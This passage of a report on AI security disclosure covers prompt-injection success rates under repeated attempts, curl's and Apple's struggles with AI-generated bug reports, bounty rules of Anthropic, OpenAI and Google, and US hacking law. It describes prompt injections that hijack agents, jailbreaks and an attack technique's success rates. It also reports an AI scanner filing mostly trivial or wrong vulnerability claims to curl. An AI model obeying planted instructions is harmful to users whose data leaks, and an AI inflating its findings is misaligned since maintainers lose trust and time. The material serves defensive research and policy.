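Real attempts are not fully independent, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how much difference this makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for the next model, Opus 4.6, when the model operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic's July system card includes tests of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a newer benchmark that Gray Swan developed with government institutes and AI companies. The last column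 of the table shows what the success rate would have been if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
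| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Anthropic |

The rows come from different tests, so they are a poor guide to which model is safest. Within each row, repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than simple multiplication would suggest. This is probably mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and once an attacker has succeeded on the easy ones, more attempts on the hard ones add little. In a coding setting, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, although attacks often succeeded when it was using a screen.

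Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on 14 screen-based tasks are an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts at each task, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were on one task, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

A company's published average therefore can't be compared directly with the 50% rule. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and slightly less often against two other versions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Those figures are averages over many attacks. A reporter submits only one, usually the best they have found, and it could work far more often than the average.

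Still, such attacks are probably getting harder to find. OpenAI found that a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought worked more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. As models improve, a fixed 50% threshold will exclude a growing share of the attacks that still work.

### Whether rare failures should count

The forum post calls the 50% requirement "far too high" because some flaws can do substantial damage even if they are reproducible in only one scenario. It proposes a much lower threshold, or accepting a single case, and gives the example of terrorists who need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. But jailbreaks are a different kind of flaw and are outside the programme. Someone attempting a jailbreak can keep trying in private and sees at once when it has worked, while someone who plants text for other people's agents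 usually can't do either.

The objection is more persuasive when it concerns the number of victims. Anthropic points out that text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 2% of the time, about 200 users are affected. An attack that works 60% of the time but needs a tailored email to each victim might affect far fewer. The expected damage depends on the success rate, the number of agents exposed and the harm per success, but the 50% rule is based only on the success rate.

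Some harm is also hard to undo. In June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented on a test in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. He said he still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. If a new attack were drawn at random from the same pool, its chance of success would very likely be below 0.05%, but a skilled attacker does not choose attacks at random.

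The argument for OpenAI's rule is that even a low success rate can produce many successes, which are expensive to check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The organisers counted an attempt as a success only if the agent did something harmful and the attack also met their tests for concealment, so a looser definition would have produced more successes. At OpenAI's minimum payment of $250 each, the successes would have cost over $2 million. Many were presumably near-duplicates, but someone would have had to sort through them.

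Each one also takes longer to check. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing an attack work needs 5 runs if it succeeds half the time and 149 if it succeeds 2% of the time. OpenAI already knows that 3% or 4% of the injections in its own tests succeed, so it may learn little from another example at that rate unless the attack does unusual harm or exposes a weakness its engineers had not considered.

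By giving the success rate, the number of runs and the results of control runs, a reporter can prove that a rare attack is real, as OpenAI asks in its softer wording. The reviewer can also use these figures to estimate how many runs it will take to see the attack. They don't make the fix easier to find or verify, and they don't reduce the number of reports, so OpenAI would still need a way to decide which rare attacks deserve its time. The severity of the harm is a better basis for that decision than a fixed success rate. Measuring a low rate need not put anyone at risk, because OpenAI requires any victim accounts to be the researcher's own. Running an attack 200 times on those accounts affects nobody else, provided that other people's agents cannot read the planted text.

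The reported rate can still mislead if the reporter tested many variants of an attack and reported only the best one. If a reporter runs 30 variants 20 times each, and each variant really works 30% of the time, there is a 77% chance that at least one will succeed 10 or more times and appear to qualify. The reporter can avoid this by picking the best variant, deciding in advance how many more times to run it, and reporting only the new results.

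Reporters could make much of the checking automatic by supplying a script that sets up the test accounts, runs the attack and counts the successes. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. For them, 149 runs might mean a modest computing bill and a wait. A person would still have to read the script before running it, because a script from a stranger who finds ways to hijack agents could itself contain an attack.

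## curl, Apple and the flood of machine-written bug reports

A language model can write a report about a nonexistent bug in minutes, and an engineer may need hours to check it. As such reports multiplied, companies and volunteer projects began to demand more proof or limit who could report and how often. The open-source project curl has an unusually full public record of this because its maintainers publish every report they have dealt with, including invalid ones.

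### curl's bounty and what replaced it

curl is software for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. A core team of six assesses its security reports. From 2019 the project offered bounties through HackerOne, a platform that hosts reporting programmes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%.

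Only about 20% of submissions in mid-2025 were obvious machine-written nonsense, or "AI slop", according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). He suspected that AI had misled many other reporters too. The increase in bad reports explains only part of the fall in the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities. By Stenberg's figures, curl received 2 to 2.5 times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. If the number of real vulnerabilities had stayed the same, their share would have dropped from 15% to between 6% and 7.5%. It dropped further, so reporters were also finding fewer real ones. Stenberg wondered whether earlier researchers had already found the easy bugs.

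He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. He suspected money was a large part of the problem. According to HackerOne's data, curl's report volume had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. But those projects also paid bounties, so money cannot be the only reason curl fared worse.

Reports dwindled in February. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub lacked tools the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. There would still be no rewards. Reports then climbed to about double the 2025 rate, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but 15% to 16% of them were now real. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. In an interview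 for etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg credited mainly better AI tools. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some bad reports, but it can hardly explain an improvement that many projects shared.

The curl project had more work to do as the reports improved. In mid-2025, it received about two reports a week, of which one in twenty was real, or about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one report a day, including roughly one real vulnerability a week. Each real vulnerability required someone to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and draft a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work.

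The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July. It feared a surge of reports when it reopened on 3 August, but only seven arrived that week, and one was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet say whether attackers had benefited from it.

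Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and it handles only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws, but hopes outsiders will share the work. He says slop has practically disappeared since the spring, and that every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the whole bounty programme. curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

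In November 2026, Google reported receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and said that reports had become three times as long. Even an accurate duplicate can waste a reviewer's time, since someone has to read it to discover that the company already knows about the flaw.

### Apple's cap and the Bynario flaw

In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, but can ask for a higher quota. Apple confirmed the change to the Financial Times, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The company has not disclosed the limit, as Ticong (2026) noted in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

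Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac from another computer. If the owner had turned on an old password option, anyone with that password could take complete control of the machine. Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*.

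The cap initially stopped Bynario from reporting the flaw. Accounts of the Financial Times story differ. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says the firm sent five reports that year before it hit the cap, while Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* says the cap blocked five reports. Apple later contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw on 27 July.

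TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* suggests that Apple would probably have fixed the flaw sooner without the flood of bad reports. If so, the cap can account for at most eight weeks of the delay, because it did not exist before June. It may have caused a much shorter delay, since Apple's advisory credits two other researchers as well as Pesoli, and the company may have learned of the flaw from them.

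The potential harm was much greater. On 6 August Apple released an emergency fix for another Screen Sharing flaw, which let attackers in without a password, and again credited Pesoli. By 18 August the US government had listed it among flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to runZero's *Latest Apple macOS vulnerability*. If Apple had still been making Bynario wait, it could have missed a warning about a far more dangerous flaw. Bitdefender raises another risk, that frustrated researchers will sell their findings to exploit brokers instead.

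### What each filter gets wrong

Apple's cap is one of several ways to reduce the number of reports staff must check. Each of them lets in some worthless reports and blocks some valuable ones.

| Filter | Bad reports that get through | Good reports that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Working proof of concept | Real but harmless bugs | Flaws that are rare or unsafe to demonstrate |
| Reputation threshold | Careless reports from established researchers | Serious findings from newcomers |
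| Quota | A few from each of many accounts | Later findings from a productive researcher |
| Deposit | Mistakes by people who trust their AI tool | Findings from people who can't or won't pay |

A working proof of concept is the best of these, because the reviewer can judge the claim instead of the person making it. But it is weaker evidence of the reporter's effort than it used to be. Stenberg writes that producing one was once a really complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". OpenAI applies a stricter version of this filter by requiring a prompt injection to work at least half the time, which excludes some real attacks.

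GitHub relies partly on reputation in its own bug bounty. It has created an invitation-only group of verified researchers and limited public submissions. This saves time if past accuracy predicts future accuracy, but Shreateh, whom Facebook's reviewers did not know, would have started with the lowest standing in such a system.

A quota most harms researchers who find many flaws quickly. If Apple's cap were five reports and Apple granted no exceptions, Bynario would need nine 30-day waits, or 270 days, to submit 50 findings.

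Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports but decided against it. International payments and refunds would create work, and a fee would exclude some people with genuine findings. A deposit that the project returned for valid reports would be fairer. Suppose the reward is $500 and the deposit $50. Submitting a report with a 5% chance of being valid would lose $22.50 on average, while submitting one with a 15% chance would gain $32.50. But the deposit discourages bad reports only if people know their chances, and someone whose chatbot has invented a convincing bug may feel certain. A project like curl, which pays no rewards, would also be asking volunteers to risk money with no prospect of payment.

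### When proof means attacking a live system

Apple's bounty guidelines require a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and rule out AI findings that nobody has properly validated. If someone repeatedly breaks these rules, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days. A researcher must supply a working exploit to earn the full advertised reward.

Requiring a working exploit is reasonable for macOS or curl, because a researcher can attack a copy on their own computer. With a hosted AI service, outsiders usually have access only to the live system, which holds other customers' data. A reporter can describe an access-control flaw without retrieving anyone's file, but a working exploit has to retrieve one. Two test accounts are enough for this, since the reporter can use one to retrieve a file from the other. However, a company that pays more for greater access gives the reporter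 a reason to continue into an administrator's account or a customer's records. A reviewer who dismisses the test-account proof adds to that pressure, as happened at Lovable in 2026.

Apple has a good solution for its own devices, where it plants markers called Target Flags in protected parts of its operating systems. A researcher who captures one proves how much control the exploit gives, without taking anyone's data, and qualifies for faster payment. A flag is a canary planted by the vendor rather than by the reporter. Apple will even process a report from a researcher it has paused if the researcher clearly demonstrates the issue by capturing the right flag. It could extend that exception to researchers who have reached the cap.

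Apple lists Target Flags for its operating systems, where researchers can already test on their own devices. The flags would be more useful in hosted services. An AI company could plant one in a dummy customer account and another in a dummy employee account with realistic permissions. Reporters could then prove that a flaw reaches staff tools, which they cannot do with the two-account method.

### AI companies as reporters

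OpenAI and Anthropic also report flaws that their models find in other people's software. In their outbound disclosure policies, both companies promise to validate findings before reporting them. curl's experience with Anthropic shows why it matters what a company validates.

In late October, curl joined an Anthropic service that scans open-source code. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining one was backwards, as Anthropic's suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

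Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) involved something that needed fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That share was below curl's average for 2026, although the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Many of the findings involved problems that no user had run into. Stenberg thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

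An AI company can make this worse than an individual reporter can, because it can scan thousands of projects at once. It also has the resources to do more of the checking. If it files a security report only after a person has confirmed the vulnerability, and sends ordinary bugs separately at a pace the maintainers choose, it will spare volunteers much of the work.

### How long a flaw should stay private

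Reporters often give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, a convention that Google's Project Zero team helped to establish. OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws in other organizations' software, as announced in 2025, set no default deadline for disclosure. AI increases the risk that someone else will find a flaw before it is disclosed.

Suppose other people find a particular flaw at random, on average once a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within 90 days is about 22%. If AI tools raise the average to once a month, the chance is 95%. Even if the private period were only 14 days, the chance of someone else finding the flaw in that time would be 37%. Some of those people will report the flaw, but others may exploit it.

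The rise in duplicates at Google suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common, and curl also receives very detailed duplicates. In another example, Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* reports that an independent researcher had found one more Screen Sharing flaw that could be exploited without a password. The researcher never told Apple, which closed the flaw in July while fixing bugs others had reported.

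Attackers can also work backwards from a fix. Calif's researchers compared Apple's emergency update of 6 August with the previous version and had a working exploit in about four hours. This shows that users must install updates quickly, but it is a poor argument for publishing a vulnerability before there is a fix.

curl sets its timing by severity, which makes more sense than a single deadline. When a reporter found a serious flaw in autumn 2026, the team brought its next release forward by a few weeks and kept the details secret until the fix came out on 14 October, as Stenberg explained in the posts around *curl 8.23.0*. The maker of a hosted AI service, which does not have to wait for customers to update, has less reason than Apple or curl to ask for 90 days.

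## What AI companies' written rules let a tester do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tell testers to attack only their own accounts. OpenAI and Google also pay for attacks that reach a victim's account. A tester can demonstrate such an attack without breaking the first rule by using a second account of their own as the victim's. The rules are much less helpful when the account at risk belongs to an employer, a member of the company's staff or an outside service.

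### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated on 14 February, set conditions for testing the company's websites and applications. Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May and sent reporters to a public bug bounty. The bounty's rules, dated the same day, repeat the policy's clauses on accounts and data almost word for word.

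A tester must not exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and must not open data just because the flaw exposes it. A test between two of the tester's own accounts meets both conditions.

Anthropic doesn't let testers download or keep any data they collect. If they see someone's data by accident, they must say so in the report. The exception for accidents doesn't cover repeating a request after seeing a stranger's data, because the repeat is deliberate. Read literally, the ban on keeping data would also cover a screenshot of the tester's own canary. But Anthropic asked for screenshots and screen recordings in its 2025 policy, so the ban presumably applies only to other people's data.

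The account clause forbids any attack that would endanger the security or privacy of an account "that is not your own". It has no exception for a friend who agrees to act as the victim, so the tester should open both the attacker's and the victim's accounts. Under the 2026 rules, Anthropic wants testers to register these accounts with an email address from HackerOne and to put their HackerOne username in every request. This should help its staff tell a tester's second account from a customer's.

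The 2026 rules also require a working proof of concept. Reporters must submit one flaw at a time unless they need to combine several to demonstrate impact. This exception is hard to reconcile with minimal exploitation, because proving that the first flaw exists rarely requires using the second. A cautious tester would chain flaws using only their own accounts.

In 2025 Anthropic told people who were unsure whether their research fitted the rules to write to it "before proceeding". The 2026 text gives a new address and omits "before proceeding". Asking first is still sensible, although Anthropic does not say how quickly it will answer, and its promise to respond within three business days covers only submitted reports.

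The rules are most confusing about account takeovers. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded them, along with brute-force attacks (trying many passwords) on other people's accounts, and Anthropic now excludes them from rewards. But the same policy covered privilege escalation, in which a user gains powers they should not have. A bug that let one customer act as another would be both an account takeover and privilege escalation. Anthropic probably wants to discourage password guessing and break-ins, not reports of a broken access check. It has discretion over the exclusions, so a reporter who finds such a bug should describe the faulty check, demonstrate it on two accounts of their own and let Anthropic classify it.

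Testers report jailbreaks to Anthropic at a separate email address, with enough detail for the company to replicate them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get forbidden answers from a model whatever the question.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that, in its "sole determination", was a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The promise is subject to the company's own legal obligations. Reporters lose this protection if they make threats or attach conditions to the disclosure.

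### How OpenAI's and Google's rules differ

Under OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty rules, in a version from before March 2026, testers may interact only with their own accounts "unless authorized by OpenAI". SecurityWeek reports that the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, OpenAI wants the tester to stop, report it immediately and delete all copies.

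Deleting everything could destroy evidence, because one copy may be in the tester's own chat history, where OpenAI's staff could examine it. The tester should delete any screenshots or downloads but ask in the report whether to delete the conversation too.

Google's general reward rules, in a version that predates its October 2025 AI programme, are blunter: "Please, only ever target your own accounts." Google also advises testers to create an account just for testing, because it may disable the account and cannot guarantee to restore it. The AI programme has its own rules page, which anyone testing Google's Gemini models should read before relying on the general rules.

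| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (general rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts a tester may attack | Their own | Their own, unless OpenAI authorises others | Their own |
| Other people's data | Keep none and report any accidental access | Stop, report at once and delete all copies | Never try to access it |
| Telling others about the flaw | After written confirmation | After OpenAI's approval, which it aims to give within 90 days | After reasonable notice |
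| Legal promise | No legal action over good-faith research | Testing within the rules is authorised and has safe harbour | None |

OpenAI's legal promise is broader than Anthropic's because it expressly authorises testing that follows the rules, while Anthropic promises only to refrain from legal action. Google just reminds testers that they must not break the law or compromise data that isn't theirs.

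The restrictions on telling others could leave a reporter with nowhere to turn if a company doesn't reply. CERT/CC suggests going to an outside coordinator after about two weeks without a reply. But a coordinator is a third party, and Anthropic tells reporters not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to third parties without its written confirmation. OpenAI's confidentiality rule has much the same effect. Neither company is likely to want a serious flaw to go unfixed because its staff missed an email, and each could solve the problem by adding a sentence that lets reporters consult a coordinator.

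Google gives reporters more freedom to share their findings. It objects to reporters telling third parties privately "for purposes other than actually fixing the bug", but a coordinator's job is to get the bug fixed. Google also says "We buy bugs, not silence." It expects notice before publication but does not try to control what reporters publish.

Google is also the only one of the three to address many testers' worry about how to show that a flaw is severe without snooping. It tells them to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it. The reward panel will consider the maximum impact, and Google says it routinely pays more when a good report has underestimated the harm.

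But elsewhere in the same rules, Google says it judges the "actual reported impact" of a flaw, not its potential impact. It also halves the reward for a low-quality report, so a flaw worth $13,337 could earn about $6,669. Demonstrating impact is one of the things that make a report good. The two passages are compatible if Google wants the reporter to give a realistic attack scenario and works out the full extent of the damage itself. But a tester who has read only the part about quality might well look at a few more records to show impact.

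### Rewards that require a victim

Google's AI programme pays its highest standard reward, up to $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of its flagship products, according to SecurityWeek. To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, a prompt injection must hijack "a victim's agent". Neither company requires the victim to be a stranger. OpenAI's rule on accounts applies to both of its programmes, so its testers normally have to own the victim's account as well.

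This works because a server usually has no information about who is behind an account. If it gives one account the data of another, unconnected account, it will probably do the same for any similar pair.

Google's general rules give the example of a flaw that exposes a user's saved address, for which it would pay $13,337. A tester could show the flaw by saving an invented address in one account and retrieving it from another. Google would be paying for what the flaw could do to any of its users, even though the test exposed no one's real address.

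Owning both accounts creates a different problem when the target is an AI agent, because the tester also plays the victim, knows that an attack is coming and can make it easier. It is a serious result if the agent sends a private file to the attacker when the victim asks for a summary of the unread email, but the same result proves much less if the victim asks the agent to follow every instruction in the latest email. Google may reject bugs that depend on "exceedingly unlikely user interaction" and may reduce the reward when the victim has to do a lot. Reporters should give the victim's exact request so that the reviewer can judge whether an unsuspecting person would have made it.

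### Situations the rules do not settle

Employees at a business customer often share a workspace, where each has their own login but can open some of the others' files. An employee who tests for flaws there may see the login as their own, while the employer sees it as company property. Permission from a colleague, or even from the employer, would not clearly satisfy Anthropic's account clause or OpenAI's requirement that it authorise the testing itself. Google lets its Cloud customers authorise tests of applications they run on its servers, but that permission does not cover Google's own products.

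The safer choice is to set up a separate workspace with invented files and act as every member, which may mean paying for a business plan. The tester can then show, for instance, that an ordinary member can open a file reserved for administrators, without exposing a real colleague's work.

Flaws that might expose the AI company's staff accounts are harder to demonstrate. Anthropic forbids testers to trick its employees and explicitly requires them to respect employees' privacy. An employee's account also isn't the tester's own, so the tester has to stay out of it. None of the three companies' rules offers a dummy employee account to use instead. The tester can only demonstrate the flaw between customer accounts and explain why it might also affect staff.

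OpenAI's own confidential data raises a similar difficulty. The company's security rules class it as other people's data, which testers must not access, but its safety programme pays for flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. A canary doesn't help, because an outsider cannot plant one in OpenAI's internal records. The best way to follow both rules is to stop at the first unexpected glimpse of such information, treat that as the proof and let OpenAI confirm that the information is real.

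Testing an agent connected to outside services can affect companies that have not agreed to the test. OpenAI accepts reports about risks from MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software), but testers must comply with the terms of every third party involved. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic excluded third parties' systems, even those under an Anthropic web address, and told testers to follow the owners' disclosure rules. Google says it cannot authorise tests on behalf of its vendors and partners.

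If a connected service, such as a mail provider, has no disclosure policy, the tester may not know whom to ask for permission. The tester can often avoid this problem by running their own instance of the service. An agent that leaks a canary from the tester's own mail server would probably leak email from a commercial one too, if the fault lies in the agent. The tester still needs the mail provider's permission if the fault lies in the provider's software.

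Someone who wants permission for a test outside OpenAI's usual rules may struggle to find out how to get it. OpenAI says on a help page that its disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation, but the policy describes no such procedure and refers testers to the bug bounty page.

### How common such policies are

Most AI companies have published less than these three. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists. They searched bug bounty platforms, the wider web and security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report flaws.

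The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel. The policies of 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Among companies that provide AI models, 48% had policies that did so.

The researchers then recorded which AI flaws these policies accepted or excluded. To check their method, two of them independently classified 100 excerpts and agreed closely. The table shows how many times policies listed some of the main types of flaw as in or out of scope.

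| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

No policy excluded the two types that most often cross from one account to another. Companies therefore seem to agree most on wanting reports of the flaws that are hardest to prove without using someone else's account. But nine mentions among 264 vendors are too few to show what the whole industry would accept. Five vendors cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws, the same concern behind OpenAI's 50% rule.

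Promises of safe harbour were much less common than reporting channels. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. That comes to about 54 policies, or roughly one vendor in five. Most AI companies therefore don't offer testers the protection that Anthropic and OpenAI do.

The difference between the two groups probably reflects how developed a company's security team is. Companies that mentioned AI also tended to have more complete policies, so mentioning AI may not be why they added legal protection.

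The study has other limits. A company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept AI flaws under its ordinary rules. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but had fixed a prompt injection flaw. The researchers could not examine the terms of private bounties and may have missed some reporting channels. Gartner's lists favour established products over niche ones. The policy data runs only to August 2025, before Google's AI programme and Anthropic's public bounty.

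The published figures do not show how many companies restrict testing to the tester's own accounts. Piao and colleagues counted broader elements, such as lists of prohibited actions, which appeared in 60% of the policies that mentioned AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all impose the own-accounts restriction, but they are among the largest companies in the sample and may not be typical.

### What reporting forms leave out

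A tester who has followed the rules still has to submit the evidence through a form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI, examining the information explicitly requested on each form, which questions were compulsory and what happened to the report afterwards. They included forms from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as from coordinators and public incident databases.

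Between June and August 2025, the team behind the FLARE-AI reporting form consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities and bug bounty platforms. Some of the security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, so the team could see where they got stuck.

Most forms had no separate questions about the model's version or mode (such as extended thinking), how the user accessed the model, or the user's location, which can affect the developer's legal duties. Most also didn't ask separately whether the flaw was already public or soon would be.

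Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked about publication. A flaw that attackers can already read about is more urgent than one known only to its finder, so reviewers who rely on the other forms could put reports in the wrong order.

Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted few required questions, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, some of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. This is a reasonable compromise, but the team has not yet measured whether it produces more reports or speeds up triage.

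The comparison covered 12 prominent systems, so it cannot show what a typical AI company asks for. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe. Forms also change, and the team looked at Anthropic's in July 2025, ten months before the company opened its public bounty. Reports may still contain information that a form has no field for, since a careful reporter can put it in the general description.

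None of the team's categories for comparing forms covers whose accounts a tester used or whether the owners had agreed. A form could include questions about who owned each account in the test and whether anyone else's data appeared. Reviewers would then know immediately whether the tester used two test accounts or a customer's account. Anthropic already requires testers to disclose accidental access, and a direct question would make them less likely to forget.

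## Permission and consent in law and research ethics

Testers who break Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules may lose a reward. If they enter a stranger's account, they may also have committed a crime, which the company can't forgive on behalf of the stranger or the state. The intrusion may be unethical even if no prosecutor would pursue it, because the account's owner may reasonably object.

### Unauthorised access in US law

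The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. The maximum penalty for this offence is 10 years in prison, and people who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss can also sue.

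For years, courts disagreed about whether someone exceeds their access by using a valid login for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000, offered as part of an FBI operation. He used his own login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

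The Supreme Court ruled in Van Buren's favour. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so under this Act his reason for searching it did not matter.

The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, because a person either can or cannot enter a given area. A chatbot's customers can enter their own accounts but not other people's. When a tester owns both accounts used in a test, the attacking account reaches data that it shouldn't, but that data belongs to the tester and no other customer is involved.

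An access-control flaw leaves the gate up when the company meant it to be down. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also put an area off limits. A defendant might therefore argue that a server that would give any record to any customer had no gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* predicts a narrow reading of the gate metaphor, which could help such a defendant. A tester would be unwise to rely on this, because federal prosecutors take a different view.

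### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The tester must also use the results primarily to make that type of product or service safer or to protect its users. People who look for flaws to extort money from the owner don't qualify, even if they call it research.

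Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, prosecutors may not bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of service of a website that is open to the public, for example by using a pseudonym. That should reassure a tester whose second account breaks a limit of one account per person. But prosecutors may charge someone who is authorised to use only their own account on a shared web service and "instead accesses someone else's account".

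Under this policy, the company must have separated the accounts through code or configuration, but the separation does not have to work. A broken access check therefore does not give anyone permission to enter an account. The department observes that when people violate the Act, the technology "all too often" permits it.

Prosecutors must also be able to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The ChatGPT users who opened their history in March 2023 and saw strangers' conversation titles had no such knowledge beforehand. Someone who noticed the fault and kept reloading the page to collect more titles would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

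The policy leaves open whether entering a stranger's account can ever be good-faith research. A prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows good faith, even when the access was otherwise illegal. But a tester who could have used two test accounts would have trouble explaining how opening a customer's account was designed to avoid harm.

The definition also fits some AI flaws better than others. A prompt injection that leaks a user's email is clearly a security flaw, but a jailbreak that produces hate speech may not be. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend its protection to good-faith AI research.

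The protection is weaker than a law would be. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing charges. If the specialists advise against charging, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead. But the policy states that it creates no rights a defendant can enforce in court. The department can also replace the policy, as it did with the 2014 version. State prosecutors enforce their own states' computer-crime laws and don't have to follow the policy.

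A legal analysis published by JD Supra warned researchers that the policy does not affect civil liability under the Act, so private claimants can still sue. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court read the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" as focusing on technological harms, such as corrupted files. If a tester only read a customer's chats, the customer might therefore have a weak claim under the Act and a better one under privacy law. A company that had to repair its systems would have a stronger claim under the Act.

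### What a company's safe harbour covers

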